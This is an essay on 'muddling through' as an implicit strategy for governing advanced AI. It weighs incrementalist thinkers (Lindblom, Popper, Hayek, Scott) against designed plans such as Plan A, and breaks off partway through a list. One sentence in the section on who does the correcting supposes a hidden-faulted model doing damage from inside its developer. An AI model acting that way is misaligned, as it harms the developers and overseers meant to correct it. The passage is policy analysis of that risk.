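# Muddling through as an implicit theory of victory for advanced AI

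## What it means to win by muddling through

Muddling through means dealing with a large problem in limited steps from the present situation, correcting errors as they appear, without a designed end state. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom brought the phrase into policy science in 1959. His theory that governments do make policy this way, and usually should, is called incrementalism. In the debate over advanced AI, the phrase stands for the hope that people can handle very capable systems by putting them to use, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it, roughly as they did with electricity or the internet. Many governments and companies act as if this were their strategy, though few have declared it.

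The main rival to muddling through is following a deliberate plan. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published one as *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and put off superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything) until 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario, complained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that everyone else's suggestions came down to regulating a little more, regulating a little less, or "react to things as they come up". He thinks reacting will fail because events may move too fast, and because nobody can react sensibly without knowing what they are aiming for, and at present people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like".

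Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, criticized Plan A, and the Plan A team reprinted much of what he wrote in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026). Krier distrusts any large plan drawn up in advance for something as broad as AI and the economy. He holds that the trial and error societies have always used "remains the optimal approach", except for a narrow set of risks such as biosecurity. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarized Krier's position as "we should just muddle through" and called it "a really dumb strategy". Mowshowitz added that a society that does muddle through still has good reason to work out its next options beforehand.

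### Victory with and without an end state

A theory of victory describes what success would be and how present actions should lead to it. The term comes from military strategy. In writing on AI, it usually consists of a stable end state, in which the danger from AI has become negligible, and a route to it. A designed endgame is a plan, such as Plan A, that specifies the end state in advance and works back from it.

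Much of the danger concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. The companies most directly involved are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

An actor can also have a theory of victory without stating one. When a frontier developer releases a model, watches for trouble, patches what it finds and starts training a stronger model, its conduct makes sense only if the stronger model's faults will be patchable too. A legislature that waits for a serious harm before it legislates is relying on still being able to function afterwards. Both have an implicit theory of victory, one that their conduct presupposes but that nobody argues for.

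Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have come closer than most to stating such a theory. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe a world with far more advanced AI in which people and organisations stay in control. Asked what comes after that world, a question they raise themselves, they answer, "We do not know." They write that somebody at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but would have wasted the effort in trying to predict electricity or computers. They stop there because they reject scenarios of sudden, runaway progress, and so expect a later generation to be better able to predict what follows. That reason would not hold if progress did run away, and they give no other for leaving the end state blank.

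Winning by muddling through means continuing to avoid a disaster from which there is no recovery, without ever reaching a final state. If the risk of such a disaster stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and over a long enough run it falls towards zero. If successive corrections halve that yearly risk every decade, the chance of getting through stays above roughly 81 per cent however long the run lasts. Advocates of designed endgames conclude that managing risk year by year can never be enough, but the arithmetic supports that conclusion only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. A muddler therefore needs a reason to expect that it will, but doesn't need a picture of the end state.

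In practice the two camps overlap more than their quarrel suggests. Replying to Krier's criticism, Kokotajlo's team call Plan A "extremely iterative". They estimate that the default course leaves a few months at most to try out alignment methods before people must hand over to their AIs, whereas Plan A allows ten years, so they think muddling through is most likely to succeed under Plan A. One of the plan's authors went further in a comment under a critical essay, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* (2026), writing that beyond open research and a mutual power to destroy each other's computing capacity, the nations of the world "just have to muddle through" case by case.

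Plan A fixes a destination and a few hard constraints and leaves the rest to trial and error. A reader who commented on the reply to Krier observed that compulsory openness about research might well give policymakers more room to iterate, but that it is also "a very big upfront change", and a reasonable person could think it commits everyone to too much too early. That seems right. Both camps want to learn from experience, but they still disagree about how much to commit to beforehand.

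### A description, a forecast and a recommendation

Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. People also use "muddling through" to make three different claims, which should be kept separate. The description is that governments and companies deal with large problems by making small corrections. The forecast is that this approach will turn out well enough for AI. The recommendation is that this approach is better than the alternatives.

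Alexander accepts the description but rejects the forecast and the recommendation. His complaint about everybody else's suggestions is a version of the description. He rejects the forecast because, on the timeline of the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, society could go from something like normal life to control by a superintelligence within a year or two. He thinks even a nimble and competent government would struggle to respond in that time, and that the likely result is "oligarchy or extinction". He rejects the recommendation because he believes that Plan A would go better.

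Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is a milder case. The London think tank tells supporters of global AI governance that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. That is close to the incrementalist description, but Chatham House calls it a "difficult truth", which doesn't sound like an endorsement. Alexander concludes from the same observation that if governments change course only in a crisis, somebody should have a plausible plan ready for them.

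Others use the description to argue against planning. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), the newsletter writer Friedman objects that Plan A assumes an alarmed president who picks a strategy and rapidly makes the whole country follow it. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and money, courts rule on property and constitutional claims, states influence energy and construction, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. If Friedman is right, a rival to muddling through is harder to carry out than it looks, which strengthens the recommendation. But this doesn't support the forecast, because a political system too divided to execute a plan may also be too divided to correct an error in time.

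The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement anticipates part of this objection by calling Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". The team claims only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for, so saying that Washington and Beijing will never do it does not by itself contradict them. To rebut the recommendation, a critic would have to show that the plan is too unlikely to be worth pursuing, or that pursuing it would do harm.

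Some people may also recommend muddling through while expecting it to go badly, because they expect every alternative to go worse. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, sees the choice in roughly these terms, though he has not settled on an answer. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Buterin says he knows of no plan for a transition to superintelligence that is not naive, and suspects that humanity must choose between "naive and naive squared". He thinks the two sides mainly disagree about the forecast. To him, the case against Plan A makes complete sense if AI is a normal technology and no sense if superintelligence could arrive by 2030, and he does not know which is true. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the central disagreement, and says that anyone who expects no superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

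### Who does the correcting

Even as a forecast about AI alone, "we will muddle through" has two versions. They differ over who makes the corrections.

In one version, society muddles through. Businesses, courts, regulators, schools and hospitals adapt to AI as it spreads, and it spreads slowly enough for them to manage. Narayanan and Kapoor hold this view. They expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades, because organisations have to change their habits before a new capability makes much difference, and because people in high-stakes fields adopt complicated systems cautiously.

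Adapting in this sense takes a lot of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call for "serious reforms" of the institutions that have to absorb them. They want resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risk, and they treat alignment as only one defence among many. They also criticise people who defend existing professions and procedures as an end in itself. Someone who opposes every change to medical regulation, for example, is not muddling through in their sense.

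In the other version, engineers do the correcting. Developers find and repair alignment faults in each generation of models, then apply what they learn to the next. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argues that alignment has so far improved along with capability, and that this should continue because customers want products that follow instructions. He asks what researchers could have worked out about making Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model of 2026, safe if they had stopped work in 2023. Krier similarly argues that a pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have left everyone knowing far less about AI than they do now. Thomas Larsen, of the Plan A team, replied to Tabarrok that the plan does not call for stopping now. It calls for developers to scale quickly to the level of top human experts and pause there.

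Someone can believe either version without the other. If AI spreads slowly, hospitals and courts may cope tolerably with models that nobody has fully aligned. A fast spread might also be survivable if engineers keep every model well aligned, though it could still put millions out of work. Society will fail to adapt if the effects of AI arrive faster than institutions can change, whereas engineers will fail to make repairs in time if the important faults stay hidden until a model is powerful enough for them to be disastrous. Slow adoption would help little in that second case, because such a model could do its damage from inside the company that built it.

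### Muddling through and drift

Muddling through is easy to confuse with drift, in which circumstances change and a policy does not. *Litigating Policy Drift*, a political science article, gives the minimum wage as an example. If a legislature fixes the wage in dollars and never raises it, inflation reduces its value. At 3 per cent inflation, the wage buys about a quarter less after ten years, though no legislator has voted to cut it. An AI law could drift in the same way. If it covered only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and developers learned to get the same capability from less, it would apply to fewer and fewer of the systems its drafters meant to regulate.

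The political scientist Shpaizman stresses that in cases of drift, policymakers know that reality has changed. They fail to update the policy because opponents block the change, either by using a veto or by keeping the issue off the agenda. Muddling through therefore requires somebody to correct errors, not just notice them.

Technology can also produce drift. An essay on The Society Pages describes the idea of "technological drift" from Langdon Winner, the political theorist who wrote *Autonomous Technology*. Winner argues that people gradually commit themselves to networks of technical systems without realising how hard those commitments will be to escape. Each step may be small and sensible, as an incrementalist would want, but together the steps may lead to a situation that nobody chose and that is hard to leave.

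The distinction between drifting and muddling through matters for judging what governments and developers do about AI, because a drifting government and a muddling one can look the same for years. Neither has an end state in view or does anything dramatic. Observers can tell them apart only after something goes wrong, by whether anyone with authority changes course as a result. Until then, an official's description of inaction as pragmatic flexibility doesn't show which one is happening.

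### The correction loop

Muddling through depends on a correction loop in which people act, observe a harm, trace its cause, decide what to do and change course. They can complete this loop only if four conditions hold.

1. Somebody sees the harm.
2. Somebody traces its cause.
3. Somebody is able to act on what they have learned.
4. It is still possible to undo the step that caused the harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of muddling through that succeeded. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes, and everyone trading could see it happen. Observers think automated high-frequency trading played a part, but the cause was only partly traced. Regulators still had the authority to act, and they introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. Circuit breakers work whatever caused the fall, so regulators did not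 need a precise diagnosis. A halt is also easy to reverse, because the market can reopen after a few minutes.

Their example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is less reassuring. The health software company Epic built the tool, and it seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. The model relied partly on whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, a clue that is missing when a prediction would be useful. The fault was traceable, and a hospital can switch such a tool off, but the harm came to light only after the tool was in use on patients.

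All four conditions have to hold at once. Even if each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the loop would close only about two-thirds of the time. It also has to close before the harm becomes irreparable, which is Alexander's worry about speed.

The two sides of the July argument come closest to a shared standard on the condition that mistakes can be undone. Kokotajlo's team want to limit progress in AI algorithms in particular, because nobody can erase a discovered algorithm from everyone's memory. Krier would not slow AI down for that reason, but he accepts precautionary measures in biosecurity, and releasing a pathogen is a clear example of a step that nobody can take back. Both sides seem to agree that trial and error is a poor method where an error is permanent. They disagree about how much of AI carries the risk of permanent errors, as with a pathogen, and how much allows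 errors to be reversed, as in share trading.

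## Lindblom's case for small steps

Krier's preference for trial and error over grand plans has a long history in policy science. Its best-known defence, *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (Lindblom, 1959), argued that officials who seem to be muddling are often following a sound method. Lindblom, who trained as an economist and taught at Yale, published the article in *Public Administration Review*. When the journal marked its 75th anniversary with *Incrementalism*, an essay about the article, the editor called the original the journal's most cited, reprinted and downloaded article.

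### Root and branch

Lindblom opens with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. A textbook administrator would list every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and decide how much of one is worth trading for another. The administrator would then outline every possible policy, from abolishing prices to abolishing public controls, predict the results using economic theory, and choose the policy that best served those values. Lindblom calls this the rational-comprehensive method, or the root method because it starts from fundamentals each time.

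A more typical administrator tries to keep prices level, with perhaps one or two other goals in mind. This administrator compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, picks one, and expects to choose again before long. Lindblom calls this successive limited comparisons, or the branch method, because it builds outwards from the current situation. The two methods differ on five points.

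| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Officials settle them before studying policies | Officials settle them in the act of choosing a policy |
| Ends and means | Ends come first, then the means to reach them | Often nobody can separate the two |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the chosen end | Analysts agree on it, even if they want different things from it |
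| Scope of analysis | Every important factor | A few factors, with important outcomes, options and values left out |
| Role of theory | Large | Small, because officials compare each step with earlier ones |

In the 1959 article, Lindblom says that the root method is unworkable for complex questions, so officials end up using the branch method whatever they profess. He gave more of his reasons in Lindblom (1961), *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*. The federal budget then ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings, and he doubted that any person or committee could grasp it well enough to make all the comparisons a full review would need. Dividing up the work helps, but somebody still has to coordinate the parts, subordinates pass distorted facts upwards, and each subcommittee develops its own goals. Trying harder to be comprehensive could therefore make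 decisions worse.

Lindblom also quotes Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Hitch thought the mathematical models of his trade could capture most of what mattered about traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but only an almost trivial share of what mattered in a major foreign policy decision.

Lindblom argues that since every analyst leaves something out, it is better to do so on purpose. People who attempt a complete analysis omit things by accident, whereas the branch method makes its omissions "deliberate, systematic, and defensible". This seems too generous to the branch method. An administrator can decide to look only at familiar policies without knowing which of their consequences the analysis will miss. The defence therefore works better for omitted options than for omitted harms, and a correction loop has to catch harms.

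### Choosing ends and means together

Under the root method, officials rank their values before they look at policies. Lindblom argues that people rarely know their values in that much detail until they face a choice. Someone buying a car compares actual cars without first deciding how much speed, status and good looks are each worth, and may start caring about looks only after seeing a handsome one. Similarly, few people can say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they have two policies to compare.

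The 1959 article illustrates the point with an abstract example. An administrator must choose between policies X and Y, which do equally well on values a, b, c, d and e. X would provide a little more of f, and Y a little more of g. The administrator only needs to decide whether the extra f is worth more than the extra g, which doesn't require knowing what a to e are worth, or what f and g are worth in general.

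A little algebra shows why so much drops out, although Lindblom denies that officials carry any such formula in their heads. Let V be the overall value of a policy, let Δf be the extra f from X and Δg the extra g from Y, and let w stand for the worth of one more unit of each at present levels. For small differences,

V(X) − V(Y) ≈ (w_f × Δf) − (w_g × Δg).

The terms for a to e cancel. If f is lower unemployment and g is lower inflation, the administrator might have to judge whether half a percentage point off unemployment is worth a third of a point on inflation. Comparing all seven values in pairs, as the root method seems to require, would mean weighing twenty-one trade-offs instead of one.

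This simplification depends on two assumptions. The differences must be small, because the worth of an extra unit of f or g changes as people get more of it. X and Y must also be equal on the other five values. If X also damages c and nobody has noticed, the administrator can judge the trade between f and g correctly and still choose the wrong policy.

Ends and means also get mixed up because people disagree about which is which. In Lindblom's example, one official may want tax cuts for their own sake and another as a way to reach full employment. They can vote for the same cut without resolving that disagreement. In the 1959 article, liberals in Congress support more old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, and conservatives support it to weaken union demands for private pensions. If Congress had insisted on first agreeing on the purpose of pensions, it might have passed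 nothing. Lindblom therefore treats agreement on the policy itself as the practical test of whether it is good.

Agreement is a weak test of whether a policy is safe. Lindblom concedes in his 1961 paper that decision-makers often agree because of shared ideology, prejudice or "even common ignorance", when they all miss an issue that would have divided them. They can therefore find a policy acceptable without understanding what it will do.

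### How a small step limits a mistake

Lindblom expects policies to fail in part. A sensible policymaker, he says in 1959, assumes that any policy will achieve only some of what it should and will have side effects that nobody wanted. He gives four reasons why a series of small changes helps to avoid serious and lasting mistakes:

1. Earlier steps have taught the policymaker something about what similar steps will do.
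2. Nobody has to make a big leap towards a goal, which would take predictions beyond anyone's knowledge.
3. Each step tests the predictions behind the one before.
4. The policymaker can often put an error right fairly quickly, sooner than if the steps were large and far apart.

Lindblom also gives a political reason, which is that democracies change their policies almost entirely by small adjustments. The main American parties of his time disagreed about the level of unemployment benefits but not about whether to have them. He concludes that an analyst who studied radical alternatives would be studying policies that could not be adopted. This argument holds only while radical change stays off the agenda. It gave an official in 1959 a reason to ignore drastic options, but it doesn't show that those options would have been worse.

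The four main reasons for muddling through all assume that a small change in policy has small effects, or at least effects like those of the last change. This is usually true of changes to a benefit rate, but it may not be true of new AI models, because a developer can repeat a familiar training recipe with more computing power and get a system with abilities that its predecessor lacked.

Small steps also need follow-up. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching page on Lindblom's article, draws working rules from it, including that officials should try to enlarge their future options and should build measures of success and review dates into every programme. These rules are stricter than much of what is called muddling through, because an official who makes a small change and never checks the result has followed only part of the method.

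### Disjointed incrementalism

Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke developed the method further in *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), calling it disjointed incrementalism. It is incremental because analysts consider only policies close to the existing one. It is disjointed because many people in different places analyse parts of the same problem, and nobody fits the parts together.

Several habits make up the strategy, and they support each other. Analysts look at a few options and only some of their consequences. They adjust their goals to the means they have, as a city might lower its target for new housing after learning what builders charge. They redefine the problem as new information comes in. They return to it repeatedly, so overlooking something the first time matters less. And they try to move away from known ills instead of towards an ideal, a preference that the philosopher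 Karl Popper had already defended on other grounds.

Braybrooke and Lindblom also use a chart to show where the strategy applies, depending on the size of a change and how well decision-makers understand it.

| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| **High understanding** | Some administrative and technical decisions, where comprehensive analysis can work | Revolutionary and utopian decisions, for which no method exists |
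| **Low understanding** | Ordinary politics, where disjointed incrementalism fits | Wars, revolutions, crises and grand opportunities, for which nobody has a well-understood method |

Braybrooke and Lindblom recommend disjointed incrementalism only for small changes made with poor understanding, which are in the lower left of the chart. They think most political decisions belong there. The upper right is nearly empty in practice, because people hardly ever understand a huge change well enough to plan it completely.

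Those who expect AI to bring a sudden and poorly understood transformation would put it at the lower right of the chart. If they are correct, nobody can cite Braybrooke and Lindblom in support of muddling through it. But the chart doesn't support designing an endgame either, because complete planning requires high understanding, and understanding in this corner is low. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow adoption, which would in effect break the same transformation into many small changes and move it to the left. Applying the chart to AI therefore requires a separate forecast of whether the change will be sudden or gradual.

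### Watchdogs for neglected values

If every decision-maker ignores some important values, others have to protect them. Lindblom proposes that almost every interest has a "watchdog", an agency or group that will object to damage beforehand or seek redress later. A narrow-minded agency can therefore be useful, because it will defend an interest that others overlook.

The wider process is called partisan mutual adjustment, meaning coordination that arises without a central coordinator when many actors with different aims bargain with and react to one another. Lindblom developed a full theory of it in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965). Wikisum's *Lindblom the intelligence of democracy* gives the simple example of people who walk past each other on the right without anybody directing them.

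Politics is rougher than that. In his 1961 paper Lindblom distinguished three ways in which partisans adjust:

- Atomistic: each group decides as it likes and ignores the effects on others, who then adapt.
- Deferential: a group avoids any policy that would harm another, often for fear of retaliation.
- Strategic: groups work on each other through persuasion, threats, promises, alliances or direct obstruction.

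He illustrates the process with an imaginary highway programme. The President and some advisers want new roads for defence, for economic development and to relieve congestion. They ignore the effects on toll-road profits, accident deaths, homes, parks and church attendance. The states and the toll-road authorities object when the plan reaches Congress, and they win changes. The churches react only years later, when Sunday driving has reduced attendance. They may never connect the decline with the highway programme, and Lindblom says that they don't need to.

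Mutual adjustment is attractive in this example because nobody had to foresee everything, and the churches could respond without tracing the cause. It is also worrying because, as Lindblom allows, a decade may pass before anyone acts to protect a neglected value. A church can still try to win back its congregation after ten years, but a family whose house stood in the path of the road will not get it back. Lindblom admits in general terms that one agency might destroy a value before another could step in to protect it. He answers that central planners lose important values too, which is a fair comparison but offers no protection where the loss is permanent.

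The process also requires that people know when something threatens their interests, are free to organise, have enough influence to make others bargain, and can find officials who respond to pressure. Lindblom thinks the United States comes close to this, "without claiming that every interest has a sufficiently powerful watchdog". People not yet born cannot organise, so they depend on somebody living to take up their cause.

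Even active groups may get more or less influence than they should. Lindblom supposes that policy will respond more to values that are widely shared or strongly held, and he thinks it a merit of the system that aggrieved groups can demand concessions in return for their continued consent to democracy. He admits that this can become blackmail, "as perhaps it has been in the fight against desegregation". White segregationists had senators and committee chairmen to bargain for them in those years, while Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting, so bargaining gave weight to the values of people who had political representation.

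Wikisum also notes that later work on social choice, the mathematical study of group decisions, conflicts with Lindblom's optimism. Richard McKelvey, for instance, proved in 1976 that when a majority has to settle several issues at once, a series of votes can usually lead from any policy to almost any other. Whoever controls the order of the votes then has great power over the result. The theorem doesn't refute Lindblom, because the partisans he describes do much more than vote, but it removes one reason to assume that a long series of adjustments will settle on a fair balance of interests.

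### The evidence from budgets

Lindblom's own examples mostly illustrate his theory rather than test it. Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky provided an early statistical test in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966). They collected the yearly budget requests of 56 American agencies outside defence from 1947 to 1963, along with the sums Congress granted, and asked whether simple rules could reproduce the figures.

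In the simplest version, an agency asks for a fixed percentage of what it got last year, and Congress grants a fixed percentage of the request:

request this year = β × grant last year + a random term

grant this year = α × request this year + a random term

Other versions allow for an agency padding its request after a cut, or for Congress taking account of an earlier departure from its usual practice. The three researchers estimated the equations separately for each agency and looked for years in which the percentages had shifted. The equations fit the actual figures closely, and the simple versions fit best for most agencies. Many of the shifts came around the time Eisenhower succeeded Truman. Between shifts, officials behaved as if they started from last year's budget and argued about the increase, much as Lindblom had said.

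Suppose β is 1.10 and α is 0.97. The agency asks for 10 per cent more than last year, Congress trims the request by 3 per cent, and the budget grows by about 6.7 per cent a year. After ten years it has nearly doubled, although nobody proposed doubling it.

The study is good but limited evidence for incrementalism as a description. Budgets that rise steadily are easy to fit, since last year's figure is always a good guide to this year's. An agency's total can also grow smoothly while it scraps one programme and starts another. Later researchers, using longer records, found long periods of small changes broken by occasional very large ones. The study was never evidence for incrementalism as a recommendation, because the equations would look the same whether an agency that gets 6.7 per cent more every year was learning from experience or repeating a mistake on a growing scale.

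### Fast small steps

Critics, including Yehezkel Dror, soon complained that incrementalism justified inertia. Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise that treated fundamental decisions separately. Lindblom replied in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), where he distinguished several ideas that he thought readers had conflated.

Incremental politics means changing policy by small steps. Simple incremental analysis means studying only options that differ slightly from the status quo. Disjointed incrementalism includes that restriction and adds the other habits Lindblom had described with Braybrooke, such as repeated trials and attention to ills. Strategic analysis is broader still, covering any thoughtful choice of shortcuts for simplifying a problem too complex to analyse completely, even if those shortcuts don't limit the analyst to small changes.

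Lindblom now took strategic analysis, rather than completeness, as the ideal. This makes his position easier to defend but less distinctive. An analyst could study a radical proposal strategically, and so could Plan A's designers, who don't claim to have worked out everything. His remaining disagreement with planners is that he thinks most policy should still move in small steps.

Lindblom argued that a quick succession of small steps can transform the status quo sooner than a rare major reform, partly because small changes provoke less resistance. The figures for the growing agency support him. But moving quickly leaves less time to learn from each step. If a policy's effects take five years to appear and officials take a new step every year, they will take several more steps before they can judge the first, without the feedback that was supposed to justify small steps.

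*Incrementalism*, the anniversary essay, describes Lindblom's work of this period as applied theory that readers misunderstood, and says that despite its many citations it "did not produce a vibrant research program". Social Science Works, in *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, remarks that people probably refer to his books of 1963 and 1965 more often than they read them. This may help explain why "muddling through" came to mean little more than coping, although Lindblom had defended a method with conditions attached.

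### The privileged position of business

Lindblom came to doubt one of those conditions, that competing interests would keep each other in check. In *Politics and Markets* (1977) he argued that business holds a privileged position in market democracies. Executives decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to hire. Voters punish governments for unemployment and stagnation, but governments can't order companies to invest, so they have to offer inducements. Business therefore influences policy even when it doesn't lobby, because officials avoid policies they expect to discourage investment or hiring.

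Trade unions and conservation groups lack the hold that business has over officials, so they must campaign for what they want. The watchdogs in Lindblom's earlier theory are therefore guarding against an interest that officials are already anxious to please. Lindblom made the point again in 1982, comparing the market to a prison. He argued that a reform that threatens profits is punished automatically, because companies invest less and jobs disappear, even if nobody conspires.

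He also thought business shapes what people ask for. Citizens hear business's views so often, he argued, that they stop questioning matters such as the powers of corporations or the distribution of wealth. He called this circularity, because leaders help to form the public wishes that are supposed to control them. He thought mutual adjustment was weak or absent on these "grand issues", although it still worked on everyday questions. Mobil, the oil company, bought a full-page advertisement against the book in the *New York Times*.

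The doubt applies directly to the correction loop. A government may see a harm, know its cause and have the legal power to act, yet hold back for fear of losing investment. The risk is greatest where the industry that needs correcting is also the one officials are counting on for growth, as many governments now count on AI. Lindblom never gave up incrementalism over this doubt, and he defended it in a 1979 article, two years after the book. But small steps correct errors only if someone is able to take them, and by then he no longer believed that ordinary competition among interests could guarantee that.

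## Popper, Hayek and Scott against the blueprint

Lindblom defended small steps mostly by describing what officials can manage. Three other writers attacked the alternative, which is to design a whole society and then build it: the philosopher of science Karl Popper, the economist Friedrich Hayek, and James C. Scott, a political scientist who studied peasants and the states that tried to govern them. They made different arguments, and none of them proved that big plans fail, though people often cite the three together as if they all had.

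### Popper on errors nobody can trace

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted "Utopian social engineering" with piecemeal engineering. A utopian engineer draws a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to match, while a piecemeal engineer picks an urgent evil such as unemployment, makes a limited change to an institution to reduce it, compares the result with what was expected, and adjusts. Popper preferred fighting misery to pursuing happiness, partly because people find it easier to agree on what makes them miserable than on what would make them happy.

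Popper's first objection to the blueprint is that it makes causes hard to identify. In a passage that Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes, he advises reformers to avoid changes so complex that they cannot "disentangle causes and effects". If a government changes one institution and unemployment rises, that change is the obvious candidate. If it changes ten at once, the cause could be any of the ten changes or an interaction between any of the 45 pairs, and the government can't identify which from one bad result. It could compare different combinations in different regions, but that would be the sort of experiment Popper recommends.

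When something goes wrong, utopian planners don't know the cause, so they have to improvise. Popper called this "unplanned planning", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The planners end up muddling through, but with worse information than if they had changed one thing at a time.

Popper's second objection is that planners will suppress criticism. Rebuilding a society disrupts many people's lives for years, and planners need great power to override those who complain. Once complaining becomes dangerous, the planners stop hearing about their mistakes. They are also tempted to remould people who don't fit the design. Soviet collectivisation of farming followed this pattern. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that some 10 million people died, either from famine or because they were peasants killed for resisting.

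In *The Open Society as an Enemy* (2024), the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander doubts that Popper's objection applies only to utopians. He points out that all societies carry out projects that hurt some people and benefit others, and that all need leaders who can strike compromises. He also describes how long big projects take. London's Elizabeth Line was first suggested in 1919 and opened in 2022. The plan outlasted many governments, and none of them had to silence its critics. Popper's objection therefore applies most clearly to plans that will fail if people are allowed to turn back.

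Popper's third objection is a short logical argument from *The Poverty of Historicism* against historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a known destination.

1. What people know affects what happens in society.
2. Knowledge grows, and nobody can know today what people will discover later, or they would have discovered it already.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of society.

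The conclusion is too broad. The argument does rule out predictions that depend on what a future discovery will be, but a demographer can still estimate the number of pensioners in twenty years. The argument is also a problem for incrementalists, because anyone who relies on later discoveries to repair today's mistakes is forecasting future knowledge too.

### How large a piecemeal reform can be

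Popper's "piecemeal" reforms could be large, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method as small in scale, changing one institution at a time. He accepted blueprints for single institutions, and his examples, which McKenzie Alexander quotes, include health insurance, unemployment insurance and "anti-depression budgeting". In *The Poverty of Historicism* he went further, allowing that piecemeal reformers might rewrite a constitution, or pursue more equal incomes through a series of reforms that eventually altered the class structure. He thought they differed from utopians less in the scale of their work than in their caution and readiness for surprises.

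Britain's National Health Service arguably counts as piecemeal social engineering in Popper's sense, even though the government launched it across the country on a single day in July 1948. It was aimed at an identified evil, and later governments have reorganised it many times.

If size doesn't separate the two kinds of engineering, telling them apart takes judgement, and Popper's was unreliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he classed the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal while writing these books, partly because he sympathised with the revolution and partly because outsiders knew so little.

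Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, sees a more basic problem. Popper's scientific method can compare ways of reaching a goal, but he strictly separated facts from decisions, and choosing which evil to fight is a decision. Science alone therefore can't show that the piecemeal reformer's goals are more rational than the utopian's. This is a fair criticism of Popper's claim to have made politics scientific, but it does less to weaken his point about tracing errors, which matters to reformers whatever their goals are.

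### Hayek on knowledge no planner has

Hayek's argument would apply even to planners who welcomed criticism and could trace every error. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) grants that if one mind knew all the relevant facts, everyone's preferences and the available resources, working out the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. But no one ever knows all this, because the facts are scattered among millions of people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces.

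Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Neither can easily pass this on to a central office. Officials compiling statistics have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Some of the knowledge is unspoken, because people rely on habits and rules "whose meaning we do not understand".

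Hayek's answer is the price system, and his example is tin. When somebody finds a new use for tin or a source of supply disappears, the price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing which happened. Suppose one factory can replace a kilo of tin with two kilos of aluminium, while another would need five. If tin now costs three times as much as aluminium, the first factory switches and the second keeps buying tin. The tin goes where it is harder to replace, without any official knowing how much aluminium either factory would need.

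McKenzie Alexander gives two Soviet examples of what happens without such prices. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins in an area and only 800 people died, workers still had to make all 1,000. Planners also judged factories by how much raw material they used, so sofas grew bigger and chandeliers heavier. In 1957 Khrushchev complained that the chandeliers might pull down the ceilings.

Hayek did not oppose all planning. The dispute, he wrote in the essay, was over whether one authority should plan the whole economy or many people should each plan their part. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted that governments should plan general rules that apply to everyone and that people know in advance. He compared these rules to a highway code, which tells drivers how to behave on the road but not where to go. On this basis he accepted bans on poisonous substances, limits on working hours and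 a state system of social insurance. He also admitted that prices fail when the harm falls on outsiders, as with factory smoke and some deforestation.

That is a large exception for anyone who wants to use Hayek in defence of muddling through. Tin users can respond to a shortage without knowing its cause, but people choking on smoke need to know where it comes from, and they can't learn that from the price of the factory's goods. Hayek gives a strong reason to expect that a central authority directing a whole economy will waste what people know, but no reason to expect that scattered decisions will correct a harm that nobody has to pay for. His argument is also weaker against plans that depend mainly on scientific knowledge, since he conceded that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command it.

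### Scott's four conditions for disaster

Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), asked why so many well-meant schemes had ended in catastrophe. He argued that the worst cases combined four conditions, all of them necessary:

1. Officials simplify nature and society so that they can count and control them, for example with land registers and standard surnames.
2. Those in charge believe in high modernism, an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines.
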